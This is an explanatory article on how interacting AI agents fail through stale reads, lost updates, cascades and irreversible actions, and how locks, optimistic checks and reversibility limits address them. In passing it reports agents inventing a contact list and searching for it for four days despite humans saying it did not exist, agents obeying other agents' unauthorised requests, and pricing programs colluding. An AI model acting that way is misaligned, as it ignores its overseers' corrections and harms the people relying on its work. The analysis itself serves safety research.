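# Failures among interacting AI agents, and how reversibility and coordination limits address them

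## What can go wrong when AI agents share work, and what the limits are for

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that runs in a loop: it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. The tools may let it search the web, edit a file, change a database record or send an email. There is no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, requires the loop, so a system that answers once without acting and observing the result does not qualify as an agent under its definition.

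Agents interact whenever the behaviour of one can depend on what another has done. The link may be a message in plain language, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that both can read and write. Shared state is anything that more than one agent can read or change, such as a file, a database row, a server setting or a calendar. Two agents can interact through shared state without sending each other messages. They can also interact through the outside world, as when one agent buys the last seat on a train and another agent's plan that depended on that seat fails.

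Some of these arrangements are deliberate. IMDA describes a sequence, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input; a supervisor that calls on specialist agents; and a swarm, in which agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed. Passing a task or result from one agent to another is called a handoff. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found few that had connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools already start several worker agents in parallel. Other meetings between agents are accidental. Even at companies that hadn't connected their agents, assistants working for different employees could run into each other in the same documents, calendars and codebases.

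### Why safe agents can fail together

Testing each agent on its own does not show whether the group is safe. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty version of its program and restore the right one. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those services, matching whatever version the original ran, which would later take a small share of live traffic. A listed the services and found three to repair. About 4.5 seconds into the run, B read the version of its service, which was still the faulty one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its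 list, which did not include the copy because it had not existed when A looked. Both agents reported success, but the cluster still held a trial copy of the faulty program, which would sit idle and raise no alarm until it started to receive users.

If A had gone first, B would have copied a repaired service, and if B had gone first, A's sweep would have caught the copy as a fourth fault. The run was therefore not serializable, meaning that its result could not have come from the agents working one after the other, in either order. A could be faulted slightly because its closing check listed the new copy and A judged it to be outside the incident, but that judgment was defensible given its instructions. On ten workloads in which agents contended for the same things, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Those workloads were full of collisions, so the figure doesn't show how often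 agents would fail in ordinary work.

The same conclusion holds even without bad timing. Suppose a harmful outcome requires two capabilities, and each of two agents has one of them. If one agent can read the payroll but not send email outside the firm, and the other can only send the email, neither can leak salaries alone, but they can once they are connected. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves the general point with a counterexample that needs only three capabilities, the two that combine and the forbidden one that results. The proof also shows that the problem is easy to miss because it does not appear in a map of the system that records only which single capability leads to which other one. Testing each component separately therefore cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe, though the proof does not establish how often real systems fail this way.

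### Three failures

Two AI agents keep the guest list for a party, and both open the same version of it. The first adds Maria and saves. The second, still working from the version it opened, adds Tom and saves, which removes Maria from the list. The two saves are conflicting writes, which are changes by two agents to the same or dependent things whose combined result neither intended. The loss of Maria's name is a lost update, and the second agent's old copy is a stale read, a value an agent still relies on after another agent has changed it. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, under the common default that the last save wins. All 20 trials ended in silent overwrites. The test forced the collision, so it shows only that the default set-up does not prevent the loss.

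Language-model agents are especially prone to stale reads. Lyu and colleagues explain that a value an agent reads goes into its context, the running text record the model works from, and stays there unchanged. Every later step relies on the old value unless the agent reads again or receives a notice. The value also has more time to go out of date, because an agent may reason for minutes, while an ordinary database transaction takes milliseconds.

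The second failure is the cascade, in which one agent's error or action causes errors or actions by others. In IMDA's example, a model in a supply chain invents a stock figure, and later steps reorder too much or too little as a result. A similar cascade occurred in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents lost mostly time, but the same chain could have ended in purchases or deletions.

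An action is irreversible if no available later action can remove its effects. Suppose a negotiating agent wrongly reports that a customer has accepted a price, when the customer only asked for a quote, and a correspondence agent then emails the customer a binding contract. Sending that email is irreversible. IMDA contrasts this with an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule a meeting after an error. The correspondence agent's only error was to act on the other agent's report without checking it, and current models readily do that. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so models treat a request from another agent as a legitimate instruction even when nobody authorised it.

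All three failures also happen in human offices. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the study, acknowledges that none of the failure modes is entirely new. It says the difference is that AI agents act faster and at a larger scale, with fewer chances for a person to step in.

### Two families of limits

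A coordination limit is a rule on who may change what, when and in which order. The oldest form is the lock, a temporary exclusive right to read or change something. With a lock, the second assistant would have had to wait until the first had finished with the guest list, and would then have opened a list that included Maria. The alternative is an optimistic check, which lets both assistants work freely but tests, before a change becomes final, whether what the agent read has changed in the meantime. The second assistant's save would then have failed. A cruder rule gives each agent its own files. If each assistant had kept a separate list, Maria's entry would not have been lost. But this rule would not have prevented the failure on the server cluster, because A and B were already changing different things and the problem lay in what B had read.

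A reversibility limit lets agents act freely only where someone can undo the effect, and requires delay or approval elsewhere. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, built such a rule for its own IT support. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, were low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, subject to regular audits of a sample. For another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The remaining 10%, which includes security changes, combines high severity with limited reversibility.

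This is one company's account of one agent. Sorting actions by how easily they can be undone is harder with several agents, because an action that was easy to undo may no longer be once another agent has built on it. Often the only remaining option is compensation, a later action that offsets the first, as a refund offsets a charge.

Coordination limits address conflicting writes and stale reads, and reversibility limits address irreversible actions. Neither is a good substitute for the other. An undo button would not have brought Maria back, because nobody knew she had vanished, and a lock on the customer's file would not have stopped the contract from going out.

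Dealing with cascades, in which one agent's error spreads to others, takes both coordination limits and reversibility. Making agents take strict turns is not enough, because they will still pass on an invented stock figure. A rule about when an agent may act on a handoff gives more protection. Reid and colleagues imagine a chatbot that asks a booking agent, in free text, to book a contractor a flight to Sydney. The request omits the departure airport and cabin class, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the handoff is a form, the booking cannot proceed until someone fills in the empty fields. A form will not catch a plausible falsehood in a completed field. For errors that get through, the remedies are a circuit breaker, which halts activity automatically when a measured limit is crossed,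 and restoring the system to its last good state. Restoring the system works only if the agents have done nothing irreversible since that state.

### Shared goals, differing goals and unwanted cooperation

The discussion so far has assumed that the agents are roughly on the same side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between them is desirable.

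Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Having the same goal means ranking all outcomes identically, as two players do if they care only whether their team wins. To show that a shared goal is not enough, Hammond and colleagues gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. One was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on a convention of pulling to the left, taken from Indian rules. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but the specialised copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

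Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though cooperation could have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. IMDA gives an example within a single company, where a customer-support agent grants refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.

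Finally, agents can collude, which means cooperating when nobody outside the group wants them to, especially in markets. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that after German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. They treat this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices up.

Hammond and colleagues count cascades, the spread of errors between agents, among their seven risk factors, which are conditions that can contribute to any of the three kinds of failure, whatever the agents' goals. Most conflicting writes inside one organisation roughly count as miscoordination. For example, agents A and B on the server cluster had different tasks, but a faulty copy helped with neither.

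A rule is often enough for agents like these. Hammond and colleagues observe that if agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because the leader gains nothing by lying and the followers gain nothing by deviating. A lock or a fixed order in effect builds such an announcement into the software.

Coordination limits and reversibility don't resolve conflicts between agents with opposed goals. If the refund agent and the revenue agent must act in a strict order, the order only decides which of them gets its way. Two pricing programs can drift upwards together without ever touching the same record, so locks would not stop them, and neither would making every price change reversible. Easy cancellation can also harm others. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its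 user can decide later and cancel the rest. Each booking is reversible, but in the meantime nobody else can get a table. Spoofing in financial markets, where a trader places orders to mislead others and then withdraws them, exploits the same freedom to cancel. A rule also needs someone with the power to impose it, and there may be no such person when the agents belong to different organisations. The Australian study sorts deployments into three tiers on this basis.

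More capable models may reduce the need to engineer against miscoordination, but probably not in every case. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse with capability. That seems right for the emergency vehicles but is less convincing for the server cluster. The failure there arose because B had no information that A's repair was coming, not because B reasoned badly about A. A more capable model in B's place would still have needed a reason to ask. Hammond and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that agents must know when, and about what, to coordinate, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation.

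Judging how well the limits work requires several kinds of evidence, and Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend combining methods because none is sufficient alone. Theory can show that a failure is possible, or that a rule prevents it under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold in practice. Controlled experiments can isolate a limit's effect by running the same task with and without it, but researchers choose the tasks, often to make agents conflict, and the results become outdated as models improve. Studies of logs, code repositories and working deployments capture real work but seldom show what would have happened under a different rule. Incident reports establish that a failure has occurred outside the laboratory, and sometimes how, but they cannot provide a failure rate because they cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Official guidance,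 such as IMDA's framework or the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), records what public bodies advise, and its weight depends on the evidence behind each recommendation.

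## Theory: when two agents write to the same thing

A shop has 10 units of a product in stock. One agent handles web orders, another handles phone orders, and both read 10 from the shop's stock record. The web agent sells 3 units and writes 7 into the record. The phone agent, still working from 10, sells 4 units and writes 6. Only 3 units remain, but the record shows 6. If the phone agent had written first, the record would show 7. If one agent had finished updating the record before the other read it, the record would show 3, whichever went first.

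This is a lost update, like Maria's disappearance from the guest list, and it happens partly because of how the agents write. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a blind write, which sets a value regardless of what it replaces, from a write that builds on the existing value. If each agent told the database to subtract its sale instead of writing a new total, the record would end at 3 whichever agent wrote first. Subtraction doesn't help when the decision to sell depended on the old figure. With 5 units in stock, each agent would see enough for its own order, and the two sales would leave the record at −2.

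Lost updates also occur in released software. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced one in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, by running one of the project's own tests. The application gave no warning that a change had been lost.

A stale read can do harm even if nobody overwrites anything. In Khan's hypothetical example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June from a shared record and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June.

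Sometimes each write is fine alone but together they break a rule, which database researchers call write skew. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A clean-up agent searches a codebase, finds that nothing uses a certain setting, and deletes the setting's definition. At the same time, a debugging agent sees the definition and adds a line that uses it. The agents edit different files, so the standard tools merge their changes without reporting a conflict, and the program now uses a setting that is no longer defined.

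### Serializability and the precedence graph

Judging all of these examples requires a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the task. The usual one is serializability, which requires that the agents could have reached the same result by working one after another. Any order will do, because if each agent works correctly alone, any sequence of them should be acceptable.

Checking this directly is laborious, since three agents have 6 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Database theory uses a shortcut called the precedence graph. The graph has one point for each agent, and an arrow from agent X to agent Y whenever both accessed the same thing, at least one of them changed it, and X accessed it first. The arrow means that X has to come before Y in any equivalent sequence. If the arrows never form a loop, the agents can be lined up so that every arrow points forward, and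 running them one at a time in that order gives the same result.

In the shop, the web agent read the stock before the phone agent changed it, so an arrow runs from web to phone. The phone agent also read the stock before the web agent changed it, so another arrow runs back. The arrows form a loop, meaning each agent would have to come before the other. The clean-up agent and the debugging agent also form a loop, even though they wrote to different files, because each read something that the other then changed.

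A loop in the graph doesn't prove that the result is wrong. Suppose agent P reads a headline, Q replaces it without reading it, P replaces Q's version with its own, and R replaces that without reading it. The graph has arrows both ways between P and Q, which form a loop. But the outcome is the same as if P, Q and R had worked in that order, because in both cases P reads the original headline and R's is the last one written. The graph test is stricter than serializability itself, so it rejects some harmless runs but never accepts a harmful one.

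Serializability rules out results that no sequence could produce, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent acts on the latest information. The flight booking for the wrong date passes the test if the agent that moved the trip never looked at the bookings. There is then only one arrow, from the flight agent to the date change, and the result matches a sequence in which the flight agent booked first and the date changed afterwards, even though the user has the wrong ticket.

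### Why separate things to write are not enough

The failed repair on the live server cluster shows how the graph works on a real run. Agent A was repairing the faulty services while agent B made a trial copy of one of them, geo.

| Time | Step | What the agents now rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three faulty ones, including geo | A takes these three to be the whole problem |
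| 4.5 s | B reads which version geo runs | B takes the faulty version to be the right one to copy |
| 6.1 s | B creates the trial copy with the faulty version | A's list is now incomplete |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list | B's reading of geo is now out of date |

A listed the services before B added one, so an arrow runs from A to B. B read geo's version before A changed it, so an arrow runs from B to A. The two arrows form a loop, which is consistent with the end state, since running the agents one after the other in either order could not have produced it. The arrow from A to B is easy to overlook because the added service didn't exist when A made its list. A had in effect read "all services in the cluster", and B changed which services that included.

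A common precaution is to give each agent its own things to change. Lyu and colleagues note that Claude Code, a programming tool, instructs its teams of agents to work on separate sets of files. A and B were already separated this way, but it did not help because B had to read what A was changing, and the rule that was broken, that the copy should match the original, covered things assigned to both agents.

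It can be hard to keep agents' writes separate. Mraz and colleagues describe a job on Django, a framework for building websites, in which one agent removes an obsolete option from the core and three others update the code that uses it. The plan gives each of the three its own part of the codebase, but two of them write to the same test file, and one version replaces the other. The tests still pass, but some of them now run with the wrong setup.

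Putting the tasks in order doesn't prevent every failure either. In the same job, an agent that starts only after the core change has finished still fails, because its code uses a stored value that the core agent deleted. The plan recorded the order of the tasks but not what each one relied on. When Mraz and colleagues ran the job, doing the tasks one at a time succeeded. Running them in parallel with only their order fixed cut the time by about 40% but produced errors. The planner added the missing dependencies only after a failed run revealed them. The parallel plan then succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time. These results are averages over five runs of a single job.

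Another approach gives every agent a private copy of everything and merges the copies at the end. Merging tools compare text, so they catch two edits to the same line but miss a deleted setting that another file still uses. The approach also doesn't work for a live cluster, because nobody can make a private copy of one.

### Locks and optimistic checks

Databases enforce serializability in two main ways. One is two-phase locking, in which an agent takes a shared lock before it reads something and an exclusive lock before it changes something. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same thing, but an exclusive lock blocks all other agents. In the version that Lyu and colleagues describe, an agent keeps all its locks until it commits, which makes its changes final. If it released them earlier, another agent could act on the same data between its read and its write.

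An optimistic check uses no locks. Each agent records what it reads and keeps its changes in a private buffer until it tries to commit. If nothing it read has changed since, the system applies all its changes at once. Otherwise, the system discards them and the agent starts again. In the shop, the web agent would commit 7. The phone agent's save would then fail because the 10 it read had changed, and on its second attempt it would read 7 and write 3.

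A lock on the trip date would delay the user's change until the flight agent had booked 14 June, so the ticket would still be wrong. An optimistic check would detect the new date and stop the booking, provided the booking system allows the check to run before the purchase.

Both methods remain logically sound for agents, but agents break the assumptions that made them practical:

- **Long thinking time.** An agent keeps its locks while it reasons, and everybody else who needs the same things has to wait.
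- **Broad reading.** Agents search whole codebases and list whole clusters to get their bearings. Everything they read needs a lock or a check, so the chance of a collision rises.
- **Costly retries.** A failed optimistic check discards all the reasoning and tool calls behind the attempt, which the user has already paid for.
- **Live systems.** An optimistic check needs somewhere to hold unfinished changes, and locking needs a way to undo them when it has to interrupt an agent. A change to a running cluster takes effect at once, and the agent often has to see that effect before it can decide what to do next.

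Lyu and colleagues replayed the server case to measure how much time coordination takes. Running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds. Running them in parallel without coordination took 31.8 seconds but gave the wrong result. Locking gave the right result but took 53.1 seconds, because the agents blocked each other and B had to start over. The optimistic check also gave the right result but took 63.7 seconds. B had begun by reading the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a collision, and B lost about 32 seconds of work. On this task, both classical methods were slower than running the agents one after the other. Lyu and colleagues propose notifying the affected agent and letting it repair its own work instead.

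Coordination adds less overhead when collisions are rarer. Khan tested locking and a form of optimistic check on three short team tasks, with 100 sessions for each combination of task and method. Locking raised costs by at most 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The optimistic check used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) on one task. In a separate test with more contention, the overhead rose linearly with the share of attempts that failed, at roughly one repeated generation per failure. These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who chose tasks in which the agents were bound to collide and had more work to lose.

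How often an optimistic check fails also depends on what it compares. The simplest version gives each record a version number and rejects an update if that number has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that the number also changes for trivial reasons. Suppose an agent wants to publish a dataset that has passed validation. A routine audit note and a failed validation both raise the version number, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe. In tests on a real database with sixteen kinds of operation, a version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a simultaneous, harmless change. A check on the conditions the action requires, such as "validation passed", blocked none of these safe actions and stopped every unsafe action that its conditions covered. But it missed all five additional hazards that nobody had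 written into those conditions.

A version check can also fail when the agent itself supplies the version number. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, some small models gave a different version number from the one they had seen, and the check passed if another agent's change had advanced the record to that number. Unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions. When the surrounding software stored the version number instead, no unsafe changes got through.

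Whether an outdated value matters also depends on the agent's job. Khan took cases in which an agent had read a shared entry too early and asked the agent to decide again with the value it had missed. A reviewer, whose task was to assess the shared document, changed its verdict in all 43 cases. An engineer changed its answer in 18 of 33 cases. An editor writing its own definition did not change its answer in any of 100 cases, so a strict check would have made it redo its work each time without changing the result.

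### Deadlock and endless revision

Locks can cause a deadlock, in which each agent in a ring waits for the next. Suppose the web agent and the phone agent both take a shared lock to read the stock. Each then needs an exclusive lock to write, and neither can get one until the other releases its shared lock. A deadlock also occurred in the server case, about 16 seconds into the run. A needed to change geo, which B had locked for reading, and B needed to add a service to the list that A had locked for reading. The system broke the deadlock by making B release its locks, and B lost everything it had done.

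The standard illustration of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, no right fork is free. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the problem to language models that chose their actions simultaneously and without communicating. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 27 of 30 games and GPT-5.2 in 5 of 20, while agents that acted at random deadlocked in 4 of 30. With so few games, GPT-5.2's result can't be distinguished from that of the random agents. Gemini clearly did worse than they did, probably because identical copies of a model reason alike and reach for the same side. The deadlock counts include games that ran out of time and moments of gridlock that the players might have escaped, so they somewhat overstate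 permanent deadlock.

The classical solution to deadlock is to number the forks and have each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered one first. A deadlock would then require every philosopher to hold one fork while waiting for a higher-numbered one, which is impossible because whoever held the highest-numbered fork would have no higher one to wait for. Hasan and BusiReddyGari used a simpler rule, in which even-numbered philosophers reach right first and odd-numbered ones reach left. With that rule in its instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not deadlock in any of 20 games. Three rounds of discussion before each move worked equally well, but a single round made almost no difference, presumably because the agents all announced their plans at once and had no chance to react.

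A fixed order adds little overhead, but it suits the dining philosophers better than office agents because each philosopher knows from the start which two forks it needs. An agent often discovers halfway through a task that it needs another file. If that file comes earlier in the order than one it already holds, the agent has to release what it holds and begin again.

Removing the locks can leave agents working forever without finishing. In a minimal example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. If both numbers start at 16 and the agents take turns, one number ends at 8 and the other at 4. But if the agents work at the same time, and the system tells each about the other's changes so that it can correct its own, both first write 8. Each then learns that the number it relied on has changed and writes 4, then 2, then 1,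 and so on without end. Both agents respond correctly to every notice. A deadlock detector would not catch the problem, because neither agent is waiting.

The loop disappears if the system ranks the agents beforehand and sends notices only from the higher-priority agent to the other. The first agent halves once, the second takes account of the result, and both stop. Lyu and colleagues offer this as a theoretical case, and it doesn't show how often real agents get stuck this way. But two agents that keep adjusting a budget and a schedule to fit each other's latest version would be in the same kind of loop.

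### How many coordination failures are of this kind

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that many failures that researchers blame on poor communication or coordination are failures of concurrency control, the management of simultaneous access to shared things. In one example, which involves messages rather than files, one agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third begins the original plan before the correction arrives. The third agent has acted on a stale read of its messages, though the failure looks like a communication problem. They therefore recommend that developers build conflict detection and access rules into their systems from the start, and that researchers vary the amount of contention in their tests.

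The argument has some experimental support. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a programming system in which agents with isolated copies of the code succeeded on 63.3% of tasks. Agents sharing one workspace succeeded on 55.5%, slightly worse than a single agent at 57.2%.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. This is their answer to the suggestion that better models will sort out their own conflicts. A simple calculation supports this. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair has an independent 1% chance of colliding, the chance of at least one collision is 36%. With fifty agents there are 1,225 pairs, and the chance is above 99.9%. A good model may still repair a collision once it learns of it, so the calculation supports detecting conflicts more strongly than it supports any particular way of resolving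 them.

A more serious difficulty is that some coordination failures are misunderstandings about goals or meaning, which locks can't prevent. The chatbot and the booking agent that bought a business-class ticket from the wrong city worked in strict sequence, and nothing changed while either was working. The request was incomplete, and the booking agent filled the gaps with wrong guesses. In a rival diagnosis along these lines, *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, another position paper, argues that many systems of language-model agents lack genuine social interaction and a structured environment to act in.

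The assumptions behind the protocol of Lyu and colleagues suggest a way to tell concurrency failures from other failures. They assume that each agent succeeds when it works alone from a suitable starting point, and that every possible order of the tasks gives each agent such a starting point. If that is false, the tasks were specified incorrectly. So one can run the same agents one at a time, in different orders and several times, since models vary from run to run. If the failure disappears, it was probably a concurrency failure, and if it persists, it has another cause, such as a vague request, incompatible goals or a model that can't do the task.

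Yang and colleagues took categories of failure from earlier studies and assigned each a probable concurrency cause, without running such a test. They trace "inter-agent misalignment", a large category in a collection of agent logs known as MAST, to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan's study weakens the claim that stale reads explain much of the misalignment there. Khan searched 600 logs from the same collection for one precisely defined kind of stale read and found none. Most of the logs lacked the conditions for one, because the agents mainly talked to each other and seldom changed anything they shared. The search covered only the 48% of the collection that Khan's software could interpret.

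Yang and colleagues limit their thesis to agents that read or change shared things during long periods of reasoning. The thesis is convincing for such agents, and the server case is a clear example. The share of all coordination failures that involve them is unknown, partly because, as Yang and colleagues point out, current benchmarks measure overall success and don't separate lack of ability from bad timing.

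Khan's definitions are useful here because a program can apply them to a log. There are four:

- **Stale generation.** An agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then commits. In symbols, the times satisfy *read₁ < write₂ < write₁*, and the value that the first agent read differs from the one that the second wrote.
- **Phantom tool.** An agent chooses a tool from the list of those available, and someone removes the tool before the agent calls it.
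- **Causal cascade.** An agent's finished work still rests on another agent's change after the system has withdrawn that change.
- **Tool-effect reordering.** An agent issues several actions in one order and the system carries them out in another.

For each of the four failures, Khan used a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps in a small system, to find a concrete example. Khan then proved by computer that the detection software raises an alarm exactly when a log meets the formal condition. When checking a plain log for causal cascades, however, the software can raise false alarms, because the log doesn't record which changes the system withdrew and the software has to look for a broader sign.

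The catalogue also shows that protecting against one failure does not necessarily protect against the others. In 700 simulated runs, an optimistic check on shared data eliminated stale generation, but phantom tools still appeared in 21.1% of runs because the check did not cover the list of tools. The check also tested an agent's reads only if the agent wrote something, so it missed cases where an agent read an old ticket and passed the task on without writing. This happened in 3 of 100 sessions of one task with real models. In a group of agents, a conclusion can spread through conversation without anyone saving it to the shared record.

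### When no coordination is needed

Every form of coordination takes time, so it helps to know when agents can do without it. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", gives a general answer for programs spread over several machines. As Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) state it in *Keeping CALM*, a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the outcome doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. A program *P* is monotonic if more input never makes it take back an output. Formally, whenever the input *S* is contained in *T*, *P(S)* is contained in *P(T)*.

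Finding deadlocks is monotonic. Suppose each machine has only part of the information about which processes are waiting for which. Once a machine has pieced together a complete ring of waiting processes, further information may reveal more rings but cannot remove this one, so the machine can report it immediately. Finding unused data is not monotonic, because a machine may find no reference to an object, conclude that it is safe to delete, and then receive information about a reference on another machine. Before deleting anything, it has to coordinate with the other machines to make sure it has information from all of them.

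The theorem can also guide the design of shared records. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe online shopping carts that several servers update without coordinating. Adding items causes no trouble, because the servers can combine their lists. Deleting items can, because one server may receive "add" before "delete" and another the reverse. Designers avoid this problem without coordination by keeping a second list for deleted items and never removing anything from either list. Checkout still depends on having every update, so the customer's browser can send a list of all the updates in the order, and each server can wait until it has them all.

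The agents in the shop can likewise record sales without coordinating if each one adds a line to a list ("sold 3", "sold 4") and never edits a total. The list ends up with the same entries whatever order they arrive in, and no entry is lost. But the agents do need to coordinate before promising the last unit to a customer, because another agent may already have sold it in a sale that hasn't reached the list. Similarly, agents can add names to the guest list independently, but they need to coordinate to enforce a limit of 50 guests.

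As Hellerstein (2026) acknowledges in *Complete CALM*, the original proof covered a narrow class of database programs. It showed only that other programs need coordination somewhere. The newer work extends the result to any task that can be described as a table of inputs and permitted outputs, including tasks with several acceptable outputs. It also locates the need for coordination at commitments, which are decisions that irrevocably rule out a possibility. In an election with three voters, an official can announce the winner after two votes for the same candidate, without waiting for the third. After one vote for each candidate, the official can safely say that nobody has a majority yet. But before announcing that the election has ended without a winner, the official has to close the polls, and everyone has to respect that.

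For agents, the theorem applies more to the shared record than to the reasoning. A language model may reverse its conclusion after reading one more document, so designers cannot assume that its decisions are monotonic. They can still arrange the record so that most writes only add to it, and use locks and checks only for the few steps that are valid only if nothing else has happened.

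## Theory: when an action can be undone after others have relied on it

Locks and optimistic checks keep agents from interfering with one another while they work. They help less when a change is found to be wrong an hour later, after other agents have acted on it.

Suppose a shop sells a lamp for €50. At 9:00 a pricing agent misreads a competitor's offer and cuts the price to €40. A marketing agent reads the new price at 9:05 and emails it to 2,000 customers at 9:10. A purchasing agent also reads the new price, predicts a rush, and orders 300 lamps from a supplier at 9:20. The first customers pay at 9:30, and the supplier's lorry leaves at 14:00. A single write can set the price back to €50, but the time of that write determines how much it repairs.

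| Price restored at | What this repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Everything, because nobody has read the €40 | Nothing |
| 9:07 | The price record | The marketing agent still has €40 in its context and is about to send it |
| 9:15 | The price record | 2,000 emails promise €40 |
| 9:25 | The price record | The emails, and an order for 300 lamps that the supplier would still cancel free of charge |
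| 10:00 | The price for later customers | The emails, the order, and customers who have already paid €40 |
| 15:00 | The price for later customers | The same, except that the lamps are on the road and returning them costs money |

Restoring the price at 9:15 creates a new problem, because the shop then charges more than its emails promised. The manager might do better to keep the lower price for the day. The price cut itself hasn't changed, but it gets harder to reverse as other agents act on it and as outsiders' deadlines pass.

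### Recoverable schedules and cascading aborts

Database theory deals with part of this problem. It groups steps into transactions, each of which should take effect completely or not at all. If a transaction aborts, the database removes its effects. *The Problem*, the opening chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's textbook on concurrency control and recovery, distinguishes two kinds of effect: the values that the transaction wrote, and the other transactions that read those values. To remove both, the database has to restore the data and perform a cascading abort, in which it aborts the transactions that read those values, then any that read from those, and so on.

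The cascade can reach agents that never used the original data. UNSW's *Schedule Properties*, a set of university teaching notes, describes a chain of three transactions in which the last shares no data with the first but still has to abort with it. In the shop, the last transaction could be a logistics agent's booking of warehouse space for the 300 lamps. The agent never saw the price, but its booking depends on the order, which depends on the price.

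A cascade can work only if the readers have not yet committed. Suppose the marketing agent reads the pricing agent's provisional change and commits first. If the pricing agent then aborts, the database must either keep a result based on a price that was never committed or undo a commit that was supposed to be final. The database can avoid this by delaying the marketing agent's commit until the pricing agent has committed. A run is recoverable if every transaction that commits does so after all the transactions it read from. In symbols, if *Tⱼ* read from *Tᵢ* and *Tⱼ* commits, then *commitᵢ < commitⱼ*.

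Recoverable runs can still end in long cascades, and it takes a lot of bookkeeping to record which transactions read from which. Databases therefore usually go further and let transactions read only committed data. Under this rule, the marketing agent would have had to wait at 9:05 until the pricing agent committed or aborted, so it could not have relied on a value that might be undone.

In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) argue that the waiting this rule requires is too restrictive for long-running transactions. It also defeats the purpose of collaborative design, where people need to see one another's unfinished work. Both objections apply to AI agents that think for minutes and build on one another's drafts.

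Undoing a write can itself cause errors. Suppose the pricing agent changes the lamp's price from €50 to €40, and a clearance agent then sets it to €45 without reading the current price. The usual way to undo a write is to restore the value it replaced. If the pricing agent aborts, this returns the price to €50 and erases the clearance agent's €45, so the undo has caused a lost update. If the database had kept the €45 and the clearance agent then aborted too, the same method would restore the mistaken €40 instead of the correct €50.

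Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem disappears if every read and write waits until everyone who previously wrote to the same item has committed or aborted. They call such runs strict. Without that rule, restoring the previous version is safe only if nobody else has written to the item since.

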